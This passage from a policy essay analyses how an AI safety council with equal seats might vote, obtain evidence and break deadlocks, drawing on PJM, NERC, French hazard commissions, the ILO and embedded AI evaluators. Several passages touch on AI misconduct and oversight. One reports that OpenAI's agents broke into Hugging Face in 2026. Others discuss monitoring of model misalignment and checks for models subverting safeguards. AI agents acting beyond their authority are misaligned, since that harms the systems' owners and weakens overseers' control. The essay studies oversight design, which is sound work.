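If the three outside groups all rely on one test report and always vote together, they control the outcome under either default. They are right with probability 0.8, so the council is too. This is an improvement when release is the default, because the three no longer split. When holding back is the default, the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.8, because one group can no longer catch another's mistake. If the three voted together half the time and independently otherwise, the council would be right with probability 0.69 when release is the default and 0.86 when holding back is.

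If academia always follows industry and release is the default, a vote to stop the model needs industry's agreement (0.2) and that of at least one of the two remaining groups (0.96), so the council stops it with probability 0.19. When holding back is the default, the model is released only if industry favours release (0.8) and at least one of the two remaining groups agrees (0.36). The probability of release is then 0.29, and the council stops the model with probability 0.71. Losing one group's independence therefore cuts the chance of stopping the model by two-thirds when release is the default, but by less than a quarter when holding back is. This gives a council that is unsure of its members' independence a further reason to choose holding back as its default.

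### Giving some members more votes

A party that can act alone may not want equal votes. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, dealt with this by weighting votes. The United States could have built a satellite network by itself but wanted partners, and it began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which the United States could not get without some European support. If a proposal was still not approved after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. Later agreements tied votes to use of the system and required two-thirds for substantive decisions.

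Suppose that industry had eight votes on the AI council and the other three groups had four each. Under simple majority, industry could win with any one ally, and the other three groups could win without it by voting together. Industry's Shapley-Shubik index would be one half, although it had only 40% of the votes. Under a two-thirds rule, its index would still be one half, but the other three groups together would have only 12 of the 14 votes needed. The regulated companies would therefore have a veto, even though the higher threshold looks like a protection for minorities.

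Weighting votes might persuade developers to join a council they would otherwise avoid. But Intelsat's members were sharing the cost and use of a service, whereas a safety council exists partly to restrain its most capable members. Giving them votes in proportion to their computing capacity would most protect the firms that most need oversight. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, instead groups states with similar interests into chambers. Substantive decisions in its council normally need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one chamber can block them. Under the same chamber system, three industry members of the 20-seat council could veto a rule that the other 17 members supported.

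### A test on the American power grid

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in all or part of 13 American states and the District of Columbia. Its Members Committee gives equal voting weight to five sectors: generation owners, transmission owners, electric distributors, end-use customers and other suppliers. The sectors have different numbers of members and don't match the four groups of the invented council. Most members are companies or local utilities. State consumer advocates vote with the end-use customers, but state regulators and environmental groups have no vote.

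Each sector's score is the share of its votes, excluding abstentions, that are yes. A proposal passes if the five scores add up to more than 3.335 out of 5, or about two-thirds. Any two sectors that vote unanimously against a proposal can therefore block it, however few members they have.

Yoo and Blumsack (2018), in *Can capacity markets be designed by democracy?*, studied votes from 2011 on PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available in future years. Members considered six options for the curve that helps to set the price. Two would have raised prices, three would have lowered them, and one would have kept the existing curve. All six failed, and keeping the existing curve did worst, with a score of 0.336.

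Yoo and Blumsack explained this with a model in which companies vote for whatever pays them more. In the model, most members fell into either a supplier coalition or a consumer coalition, each large enough to block, and no price change could suit both. They also adapted the Banzhaf index to account for voters' preferences, which partly answers Tsebelis and Garrett.

The model predicted that suppliers could block Package 13, the most popular option, which would have lowered prices, without help from other groups. In the actual vote, four generation owners, one transmission owner and two firms that are paid to cut demand broke ranks and supported it. The suppliers therefore needed six more votes from the "other suppliers" sector, where more than half of the members were traders and financial firms with no obvious stake in the outcome. They got those votes, and the package failed with 3.113.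 It would have passed if nine members of that sector had voted yes instead of no. *The Political Complexity of Regional Electricity Policy Formation* (2018), a related network study, also found that a few swing voters push contentious proposals towards success or failure. On an AI council, the group that cares least about a question could decide it in the same way.

*RTO Governance Structures Can Affect Capacity Market Outcomes* (Blumsack and Yoo, 2020) reports that after PJM's members rejected every option, PJM sent the one it preferred to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator. This option, Package 1, had scored only 2.3 and would have raised prices the most. In practice, the members' rejection left the choice to PJM's management instead of keeping the old rule in place.

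Blumsack and Yoo also recalculated the 2011 votes under the rules of New York's grid operator, which weights sectors slightly unequally and requires 58% to pass. Package 13 would have passed with 60.4%, and in their market model it produced prices about 3.6% lower than Package 1. In their simulations of three ranked-choice systems, Package 13 won every time under two and more than 80% of the time under the third. They assumed that members would have kept the same preferences and voted honestly under different rules, which is doubtful among companies that deal with each other constantly. Still, the results show that the failure of all six options depended on PJM's threshold as well as on its members' disagreements.

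Blumsack (2020) describes similar deadlocks in 2014 and 2018, and RTO Insider's *PJM Stakeholders Vote Against All CIFP Proposals* reports that none of 20 capacity market proposals passed in another process. Less divisive matters can pass easily. In July 2026, for example, a lower committee approved new rules on payments to flexible power plants with a score of 4.756, according to minutes from PJM (2026). Equal weights and a two-thirds threshold seem to cause deadlock mainly when one side's gain is the other side's loss.

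### The data centre votes

In August 2025 PJM's board started a fast-track process on how to supply new data centres without running short of power. On 19 November members voted on 12 proposals and none passed. The minutes, *Members Committee Two Hundred Seventy-second Meeting* (PJM, 2025), record a highest score of 2.333 and a lowest of 0.261. *Supplemental Voting Results* (PJM, 2025) breaks down the vote on the proposal from PJM's staff.

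| Sector | Eligible members | Yes | No | Abstain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use customers | 37 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.100 |
| Transmission owners | 13 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.250 |
| Generation owners | 112 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.385 |
| Electric distributors | 46 | 5 | 4 | 24 | 0.556 |
| Other suppliers | 312 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.643 |
| Total | 520 | 27 | 40 | 46 | 1.933 |

No sector voted as a bloc, so assuming four united groups would have predicted this vote badly. Turnout and abstention also changed what equality meant in practice, since nine electric distributors determined a fifth of the total score, as did 14 of the 312 other suppliers. The proposal would still have failed if all 46 abstainers had voted yes, because its score would have reached only about 3.05.

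The vote was advisory. The minutes list the votes as "informational", and FOX 5 DC's *Electrical grid operator PJM members votes against proposal* quotes a PJM statement that the result was advice to its independent board, which expected to act anyway. The vote is therefore weaker evidence of how equal groups behave when they hold the final decision, because members who know someone else will decide risk little by supporting their favourite option and rejecting every compromise.

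The board announced its decision, which combined parts of several failed proposals, on 16 January 2026 in PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). New power plants built to offset the demand from data centres could connect to the grid faster, data centres without such new supply might have to cut their use before an emergency, and PJM would start work on buying extra capacity. For the cuts, the board borrowed a framework from consumer advocates and from a group of state legislators working with an environmental organisation, whose joint proposal had scored only 1.012. The board used members' ideas, but their scores did not determine which ones it chose. It also faced outside pressure. The day before the announcement, two members of the US cabinet and the governors of PJM's states had signed a statement urging changes, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center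 Demand* (2026).

PJM's board made the decision itself in January because members could not agree, but in July it overruled a proposal they had endorsed. In a second non-binding vote, in June 2026, members backed one of 13 proposals for buying the extra capacity and rejected all 11 on cutting data centres' use, the trade group Advanced Energy United reported. The successful proposal, from utilities and data centre companies, would have bought only as much capacity as large users signed up for, whereas PJM's staff wanted to cover the whole projected shortfall. In a second letter, PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), dated 27 July, the board acknowledged that the proposal had more than two-thirds support but set it aside because voluntary sign-ups might not produce enough power.

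The board's plans also needed FERC's approval. On 29 September FERC accepted the board's purchase plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over unresolved questions about who should pay, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). On 9 October it approved a register of large users but rejected the board's plan for cutting their supply, which it thought would intrude on the states' powers, as T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reported. In Tsebelis's terms, the board and FERC were the only veto players, and none of the five equal sectors was one, even when four or five of them agreed.

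The board may have been wrong to overrule the members. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and the planned purchase could shrink from about 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The members' version tied the purchase to actual sign-ups, so it would have depended less on those forecasts. But the board was worried about blackouts and had to choose before anyone knew the forecasts would fall.

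## What members outside industry can see and understand

In the calculations for the 20-seat council, each group outside industry had an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model. That chance depends on what the group's members can find out. If the developer played down its most worrying test results and the chance fell to 60%, the council would be less likely to stop the model, even though every member would still have one vote. When a decision needs three groups to agree, the probability of stopping the model would fall from 0.59 to 0.30 if release is the default, and from 0.92 to 0.71 if holding back is the default.

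A developer can leave members uninformed without lying. It chooses which tests to run and which results to write up, so members may not know what to ask for. Protections for trade secrets and national security also limit who may read the results. Even the full record may be a mass of computer logs that only a few specialists can interpret.

### Tripartism

In *Tripartism* (1991), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite examined a related problem between regulators and firms. An inspector who deals with the same firm for years can reward honesty and punish cheating, so both sides gain from cooperating. But the same closeness encourages capture, where the regulator starts to serve the firm. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion makes both capture and cooperation harder.

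Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, as a third player alongside the regulator and the firm. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and have the same standing as the regulator to bring a case under the law. An equal-seat body gives outsiders something like that place in the negotiations, but its founders have to add the rights to information and to bring a case separately.

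An invented example shows how this could prevent capture. A firm would save $10 million by skipping a safety test and spend $6 million on favours to make the regulator look away, so capture is profitable. If another group sees the same file and can sue, and winning it over would cost $5 million, the total rises to $11 million and the firm does better to run the test. But if that group relies on the firm for money or access, winning it over might cost only $1 million, and capture is profitable again at $7 million. Even three such groups would bring the total to only $9 million, which is still less than the firm would save.

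Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the role to be open to competition, so that a rival could replace a group that had grown too close to the firm. They also thought some forms of capture were desirable. A lenient regulator can leave the public better off when a rule is wasteful, and a group that insisted on punishing every breach could destroy useful cooperation.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposals, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. It concludes that their recommendations are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Such influence is a serious problem for AI, where an outside tester usually needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back. But the objection counts more against relying on one favoured group than against giving several groups access to the regulator's file.

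### France's chemical and nuclear commissions

On 21 September 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed 31 people. A 2003 law then required local information committees around France's most hazardous chemical sites. A 2012 decree replaced them with site monitoring commissions (*commissions de suivi de site*).

The prefect, who represents the national government locally, appoints members from five groups: state agencies, local elected officials, residents or environmental associations, site operators, and site employees. Under the decree, each group has the same weight in decisions, however many members it has. This is unusually close to the equal-seat model, though academia has no group of its own. The two government groups together have two-fifths of the weight, and operators and employees have another two-fifths.

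Members have a right to regular information about accidents and what operators are doing to prevent them. The commission can also bring in recognised experts to check a company's studies. If the groups vote as blocs, a majority requires three of the five groups, so residents who distrust a study need two other groups to agree before the commission can order a second opinion. The commission gives its view on the plan that restricts building near the site, but the prefect approves the plan, and the commission can't close a plant or change its permit.

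Secrecy limits these rights further. After attacks on two chemical sites in 2015, the government worried that safety documents could help saboteurs. A 2017 instruction to prefects therefore sorted information into what anyone may have, what people with a recognised interest may read under controlled conditions, and what the state withholds. The second category is a useful idea for AI because neighbours can read sensitive documents that are not published online.

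Information can still arrive late. When a fire broke out at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen in September 2019, the prefecture took five days to publish a list of the products that had burned. The plant was in the highest hazard class, for which a commission is compulsory. A French Senate inquiry reported in 2020 that the country's prevention policy had blind spots and that the public knew too little about industrial risk. This evidence about the commissions is indirect, but it suggests that their meetings had done little to inform people who did not attend.

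France's local nuclear information commissions divide votes less equally but have stronger rights to information. Some date from around 1980, and a 2006 law on nuclear transparency gave the commissions a legal basis. Elected officials hold at least half the seats. Environmental associations, unions, and a mixed group of experts and business representatives each hold at least a tenth. The operator, the nuclear safety authority and state agencies attend without a vote.

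These commissions can ask the operator and the authorities for any document they need for their work, subject to legal secrecy. They can also pay for radiation measurements, technical studies and research into local disease rates. At the Fessenheim nuclear plant, the commission hired a group of independent scientists, the GSIEN, to examine the third ten-yearly safety review. In 2011 the safety authority judged that the first reactor could run for up to ten more years if the operator strengthened its concrete base. The authority had its own experts and might have demanded this anyway, so the case is stronger evidence that outsiders can get access than that they can change a decision.

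A lack of money has limited what the nuclear commissions can do. The 2006 law allowed those set up as associations to receive part of the tax on nuclear installations, but governments did not put this into practice, even though the safety authority asked them to for years. Like the chemical commissions, the nuclear ones mostly inform and advise. Their differences still matter for the design of a council, because a resident who holds a fifth of the votes on a chemical commission but has no budget may learn less than a campaigner on a nuclear commission who has a tenth of the seats and a laboratory report.

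### Testing by permission

Outsiders who want to examine frontier AI have weaker legal rights than either kind of French commission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, tests models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but it can't make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An interruption that long would use up more than two-fifths of the invented council's forty days' notice of a release.

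British MPs have known about this weakness for years. In 2024, Research Professional News reported that a Commons committee had "major concern" about the institute's lack of access to future models. The government later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. A statutory body may still have no power to compel developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that British regulators can't test AI systems before release either.

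In November 2026 another Commons committee listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But they use different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

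The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that can require independent checks of developers' safety claims. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept. This would better inform the government but would not give academics or civil society a share in that decision.

Government can also withhold information from the other groups. The United States has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups complained that the framework was confidential and asked President Trump to publish it. With this kind of secrecy, government members of an equal-seat body might know what developers had agreed to show the state when academic and civil society members did not.

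### Working inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies backed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model isn't enough. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers can't learn by prompting the finished model. Apollo Research tests models for a living and hopes to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the testing.

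AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), one of the four open letters compared earlier, calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and private conversations as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. Under its terms, evaluators would control their own reports, be able to go straight to the company's board, and have no other significant business with the company. The company could redact a report only temporarily and to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators would also be protected from lawsuits and from the loss of funding after an unwelcome finding.

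The arrangements that followed fell short of this. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and have access to unreleased models and some training data. But OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to freely, and the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

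Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the companies' own announcements.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work. The signatories' condition on other business seems to rule out this arrangement. In terms of the tripartism example, Accenture has more to lose by displeasing Anthropic than a group without such ties would.

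### What evaluators may publish

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, has seen more of the developers' private material than most outsiders. For a review published in October 2026, it read Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained material missing from the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but judged from the withheld examples that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A council member who had read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of that monitoring.

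METR had no wider access for that review, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part, but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that study. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

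Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason not to publish a document, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a council member who has promised to protect it, unless that member works for a competitor. The industry seats on an equal-seat body would probably include rival developers.

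Some outside reviews work despite company secrecy. In early 2026 METR examined the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

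Even so, evaluators may hold back to keep their access, which can leave them partly captured even if they take no money. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and said their edits had removed nothing else important.

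Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these terms and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they do not fulfil OpenAI's promise of employee-level access. A council could treat each refusal as a reason to delay a release, which would discourage the developer from refusing.

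### Interpreting the evidence

The Hugging Face investigation also shows how hard the evidence can be to use. OpenAI first offered two days on site, but the visits eventually took six. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

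These were specialists, and a union official or a law professor who received the same files a week before a vote could do little with them, while an industry member could ask a colleague. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers one way to make the task manageable. The developer states specific safety claims, and evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. In the OpenAI project, for example, one claim is that models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. Without reading the transcripts, a council member can ask how many of them the evaluators checked, or what would have counted as an attempt. But the developer might leave out the claim that matters most, so members outside industry would need the right to add claims to the list.

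### Clearance, staff and legal powers

A council could reduce its dependence on developers by having some members vetted to read secret material, hiring its own technical staff, or obtaining a legal right to the evidence.

| Remedy | Who sees more | What can stay hidden | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared members | Those who pass the vetting | Anything the developer has not given to the state | The agency that grants clearances |
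| Independent technical staff | All members, through the staff's reports | Anything the developer withholds from the staff | Whoever appoints the head of staff |
| Statutory access | Whoever the law names | Work beyond the country's legal reach | The regulator or court that enforces access |

Security clearance is the narrowest of these remedies because it lets a person read state secrets but does not oblige a company to reveal its own. It also lets the government decide which academics and campaigners may see the evidence, and someone who has criticised the security services might fail the vetting. Those who pass can't explain their votes to the people they represent. British courts face a similar problem in some national security cases, where a cleared lawyer (a special advocate) sees the secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with the client afterwards. In 2009 the House of Lords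 ruled that terrorism suspects placed under restrictions must still be told enough about the allegations to answer them. A council could likewise give every member a summary of the secret evidence before a vote.

Technical staff would help more members, and AISI's record suggests that a public body can recruit them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than private companies. If the outside groups all followed a staff report that was right 80% of the time, the council would stop the dangerous model with probability 0.80, compared with 0.30 or 0.71 when poorly informed groups vote separately. But no group would catch the report's mistakes, as with the shared test report in the voting example. The staff's budget should cover second opinions, and any one group should be able to order one without the majority that French residents need.

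Clearance and staff are of little use if the developer can refuse to cooperate, so statutory access has to come first. One example to follow is Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. But the firms behind most of the leading models are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could do little about a model that a foreign company used only internally.

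An access law could give the full file to the council's staff as well as the regulator, and let a few cleared members from each group outside industry question the staff about it. If only the regulator had access, academic and civil society members would still depend on a secondhand account of the evidence, from the government instead of the developer.

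## How long decisions take and who decides when the body cannot

A rule usually passes through six stages: agenda, drafting, comment, vote, approval by a higher authority and entry into force. Equal representation tends to lengthen the stages in which groups have to agree with each other, mainly the agenda, drafting and vote. But much of the delay can come after the vote, while a regulator reviews the rule or companies prepare to comply.

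### Negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency

American agencies normally draft a rule themselves, publish it as a proposal, take comments and then issue the final version. In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress endorsed in a 1990 law, a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and the agency tries to agree on the proposal before it is published. The law doesn't require equal seats, but it defines consensus as unanimity unless all the members accept less, so each member starts with a veto. Supporters expected the early bargaining to save time and prevent lawsuits.

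In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) found that only 35 of the 47,603 final rules that federal agencies issued between 1983 and 1996 were negotiated. These took an average of 835 days, and a median of 651, from the notice that an agency meant to negotiate. The times ranged from 179 days for a rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River to 2,528 days for one on protecting farmworkers from pesticides.

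Twelve of the 35 came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and averaged 1,013 days, 95 fewer than the average for conventional EPA rules in an earlier study. Even this small saving is doubtful. Three more EPA negotiations were unfinished, and the average rises to 1,129 days if they are treated as ending in December 1996. The earlier study also counted preparation before the public notice, which made its figure for four rules that both studies covered 131 days longer, more than the entire apparent saving.

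Negotiation mostly added work to the drafting stage and removed no later stage, because the agency still had to publish the proposal and take comments. EPA managers spent far more time on these talks than they usually spent on a rule.

Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated EPA rules in court, compared with 26% of all EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991 and 35% of the significant rules issued under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991. With only 12 negotiated rules, six or more would be challenged about 21% of the time even if each had a 35% chance. The figures therefore don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits, but they also don't suggest that it prevents them.

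Challenges came both from groups that were not represented in the negotiations and from participants. A negotiated rule on cleaner petrol made tanker companies liable for the fuel they carried, and their trade association, which had no representative on the committee, sued. In talks on leaks from chemical equipment, the industry took part but overlooked a point about compressors, which it reopened through a lawsuit.

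Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop the procedure, called the findings "meaningless". He argued that counting from official notices made negotiations look longer than they were, and that a new Clean Air Act had delayed the equipment rule, which took 1,823 days. Coglianese replied that the count started only when an agency announced a negotiation, and that new laws delay conventional rules too. Excluding the equipment rule lowers the EPA average to 940 days. Also excluding the farmworker rule, where one party walked out and full consensus failed, lowers it to 781. But the average for conventional rules includes their slowest cases, so it would be unfair to exclude slow cases only from the negotiated rules.

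Other researchers thought time and lawsuits were too narrow a test. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) drew on interviews about eight EPA negotiations, seven of which had succeeded. Freeman and Langbein concluded from this research and its second phase that negotiation was better than the usual process at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust. Participants also found the resulting rules more acceptable. However, Langbein (2002) found in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* that negotiated outcomes may favour well-resourced interests more than conventional outcomes do. A council that spends longer drafting may therefore get a better-informed rule, but the extra meetings can favour participants with the resources to attend.

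### How the grid's standards pass

The closest large example of balanced voting on technical safety rules is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its voters belong to ten segments:

- transmission owners
- regional grid operators
- utilities that serve customers
- utilities that depend on others' transmission lines
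- generators
- electricity traders
- large users
- small users
- government bodies
- regional reliability organisations

There is no segment for academia or for civil society as a whole, and most segments represent parts of the industry.

A NERC standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote, and three-quarters of the registered ballot pool must take part. As at PJM, each segment's score is the share of its votes in favour. Under NERC's principles, no two segments may control a decision and no single segment may veto one. If all ten segments have full weight, two of them hold a fifth of the vote, far too little to pass a standard. Blocking one takes four united segments, whereas at PJM two of five are enough.

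Segments have equal weight only if each has at least ten voters. A segment with fewer gets a tenth of its normal weight per voter, so if only four small users vote, their segment counts as 0.4 of a segment. Users and government bodies usually cast few votes, which leaves utilities and generators with a larger share of the total. The rule stops three people from having as much weight as a hundred companies, but it also reduces the influence of the groups that find it hardest to organise.

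After a successful ballot, NERC's independent board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, the federal energy regulator. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it can't write the text itself.

### From the Texas blackouts to a winter standard

In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas supplies in Texas. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. Investigators had recommended better protection for power plants after a similar freeze in 2011, but NERC responded with voluntary guidance. It began work on a mandatory standard only after another cold spell in January 2018.

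| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2021 | NERC's board adopts a first standard, which requires plans for cold weather |
| 24 August 2021 | FERC approves it |
| 28 October 2022 | NERC submits a stronger standard on protecting power plants from freezing |
| 16 February 2023 | FERC approves the stronger standard but orders changes |
| 1 April 2023 | The first standard enters into force |
| 27 June 2024 | FERC approves a revised version of the stronger standard and orders more changes |
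| 1 October 2024 | The revised version enters into force |
| 18 September 2025 | FERC approves a third version |

The stronger standard took effect 1,324 days after the height of the storm. The inquiry, drafting and balloting took 620 days, FERC's first review took 111, and the other 593 passed between FERC's approval and the date the standard took effect. Balanced voting may have affected that last wait, because the segments that vote on the standard also vote on the timetable for compliance, but it can't explain the time FERC took for its review.

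Drafting by consensus also left gaps. FERC objected in 2023 that generators could too easily declare themselves unable to comply, including for commercial reasons, and that the deadlines were too long. It still approved the standard and sent the weak parts back for revision, which avoided leaving the country without a rule. A similar approach could suit AI, with a temporary rule applying while the groups argue about the details.

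### When the ballot failed

In August 2024 NERC's voters rejected a different standard that FERC had ordered. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronic inverters, and some had shut down during brief disturbances instead of staying connected. In October 2023 FERC told NERC to write standards for this equipment in stages, with the last due in November 2026.

To speed up balloting, NERC's standards committee approved waivers in December 2023 that shortened comment and ballot periods, according to NERC's *Project 2020-02 Modifications to PRC-024 (Generator Ride-through)* (2024). In the same notice, NERC warned voters that this was the last ordinary ballot and that the board might act if it failed. The third draft of the main standard, PRC-029-1, still received only 52.89% approval by the close of voting on 12 August 2024, NERC slides show. Its compliance timetable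 received 60.04%.

On 15 August the board used a special power under Section 321 of NERC's rules. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered* explains that the section applies when voters have failed to approve a standard that a government regulator ordered. This makes the board a backstop authority, which decides when the multi-stakeholder body cannot or will not.

NERC put a new version to another vote instead of having the board impose the rejected draft. It first held a technical conference and planned to remove ambiguous wording and bring the requirements closer to what manufacturers could deliver. The board could proceed if 60% voted in favour, and the new version passed in October. FERC proposed approving it in a notice published on 21 January (FERC, 2025), and the final rule appeared on 29 July (FERC, 2025).

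The board reacted within three days, but the standard took 351 days to get from the failed ballot to published approval. FERC's proposal and final decision took more than half of that time. A backstop can end a deadlock quickly, but the rule may still wait months for another body's approval.

### Fourteen years on the right to strike

The International Labour Organization (ILO) shows what can happen when nobody uses the backstop. Its Governing Body has 56 regular members: 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker representatives, so governments hold half the seats here too. The ILO's annual conference also has a committee that reviews how countries apply labour treaties, and that committee's voting rules give the three groups equal weight.

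The dispute concerned Convention No. 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association that doesn't mention strikes. A separate committee of independent experts had gradually interpreted it as including a right to strike. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) traces the employers' objections to 1989. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases that involved the convention or a right to strike, and the two sides could not agree on which countries to examine. As a result, the conference committee reviewed no cases of non-compliance that year, including those about unrelated abuses.

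The committee resumed its work, but its conclusions on individual countries no longer addressed the right to strike. This suited employers better than workers. The two sides later reached a joint agreement that left the legal question open, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

The ILO's constitution already provided for the International Court of Justice to settle disputes about labour treaties. The workers' group asked for a referral in July 2023, and the Governing Body agreed on 10 November by 33 votes to 21, with two abstentions, according to CEBRI's *The Right to Strike*. If employers and workers voted as opposing blocs, governments split 19 to 7 in favour. The referral won 61% of the votes cast for or against, so a two-thirds threshold would have blocked it.

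The Governing Body asked for an urgent answer, but the opinion came on 21 May 2026, 923 days after the referral. Written submissions lasted until September 2024, and hearings took place in October 2025. Mishra (2026) reports in *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* that the judges found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. They did not define the right's scope or conditions. The opinion is advisory, and according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike*, the Governing Body was expected to consider what to do next at its November 2026 session.

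The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association also has equal seats, with six of its 18 members from each group, but it came to accept that the convention protects the right to strike. Its members serve as individuals, which may make it easier for them to depart from their group's position. A council could use the same arrangement for technical cases, though members' constituents might then feel less well represented.

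### Compared with the pace of AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. This interval is only a rough measure of how often a council would receive new cases, because it comes from one pair of releases by one company. Cases would arrive more often with several developers releasing at different times.

| Process | Days | Multiple of 153 days |
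|---|---|---|
| Fastest negotiated rule | 179 | 1.2 |
| Grid equipment standard, from failed ballot to published approval | 351 | 2.3 |
| Right to strike, from referral to opinion | 923 | 6.0 |
| Average negotiated EPA rule | 1,013 | 6.6 |
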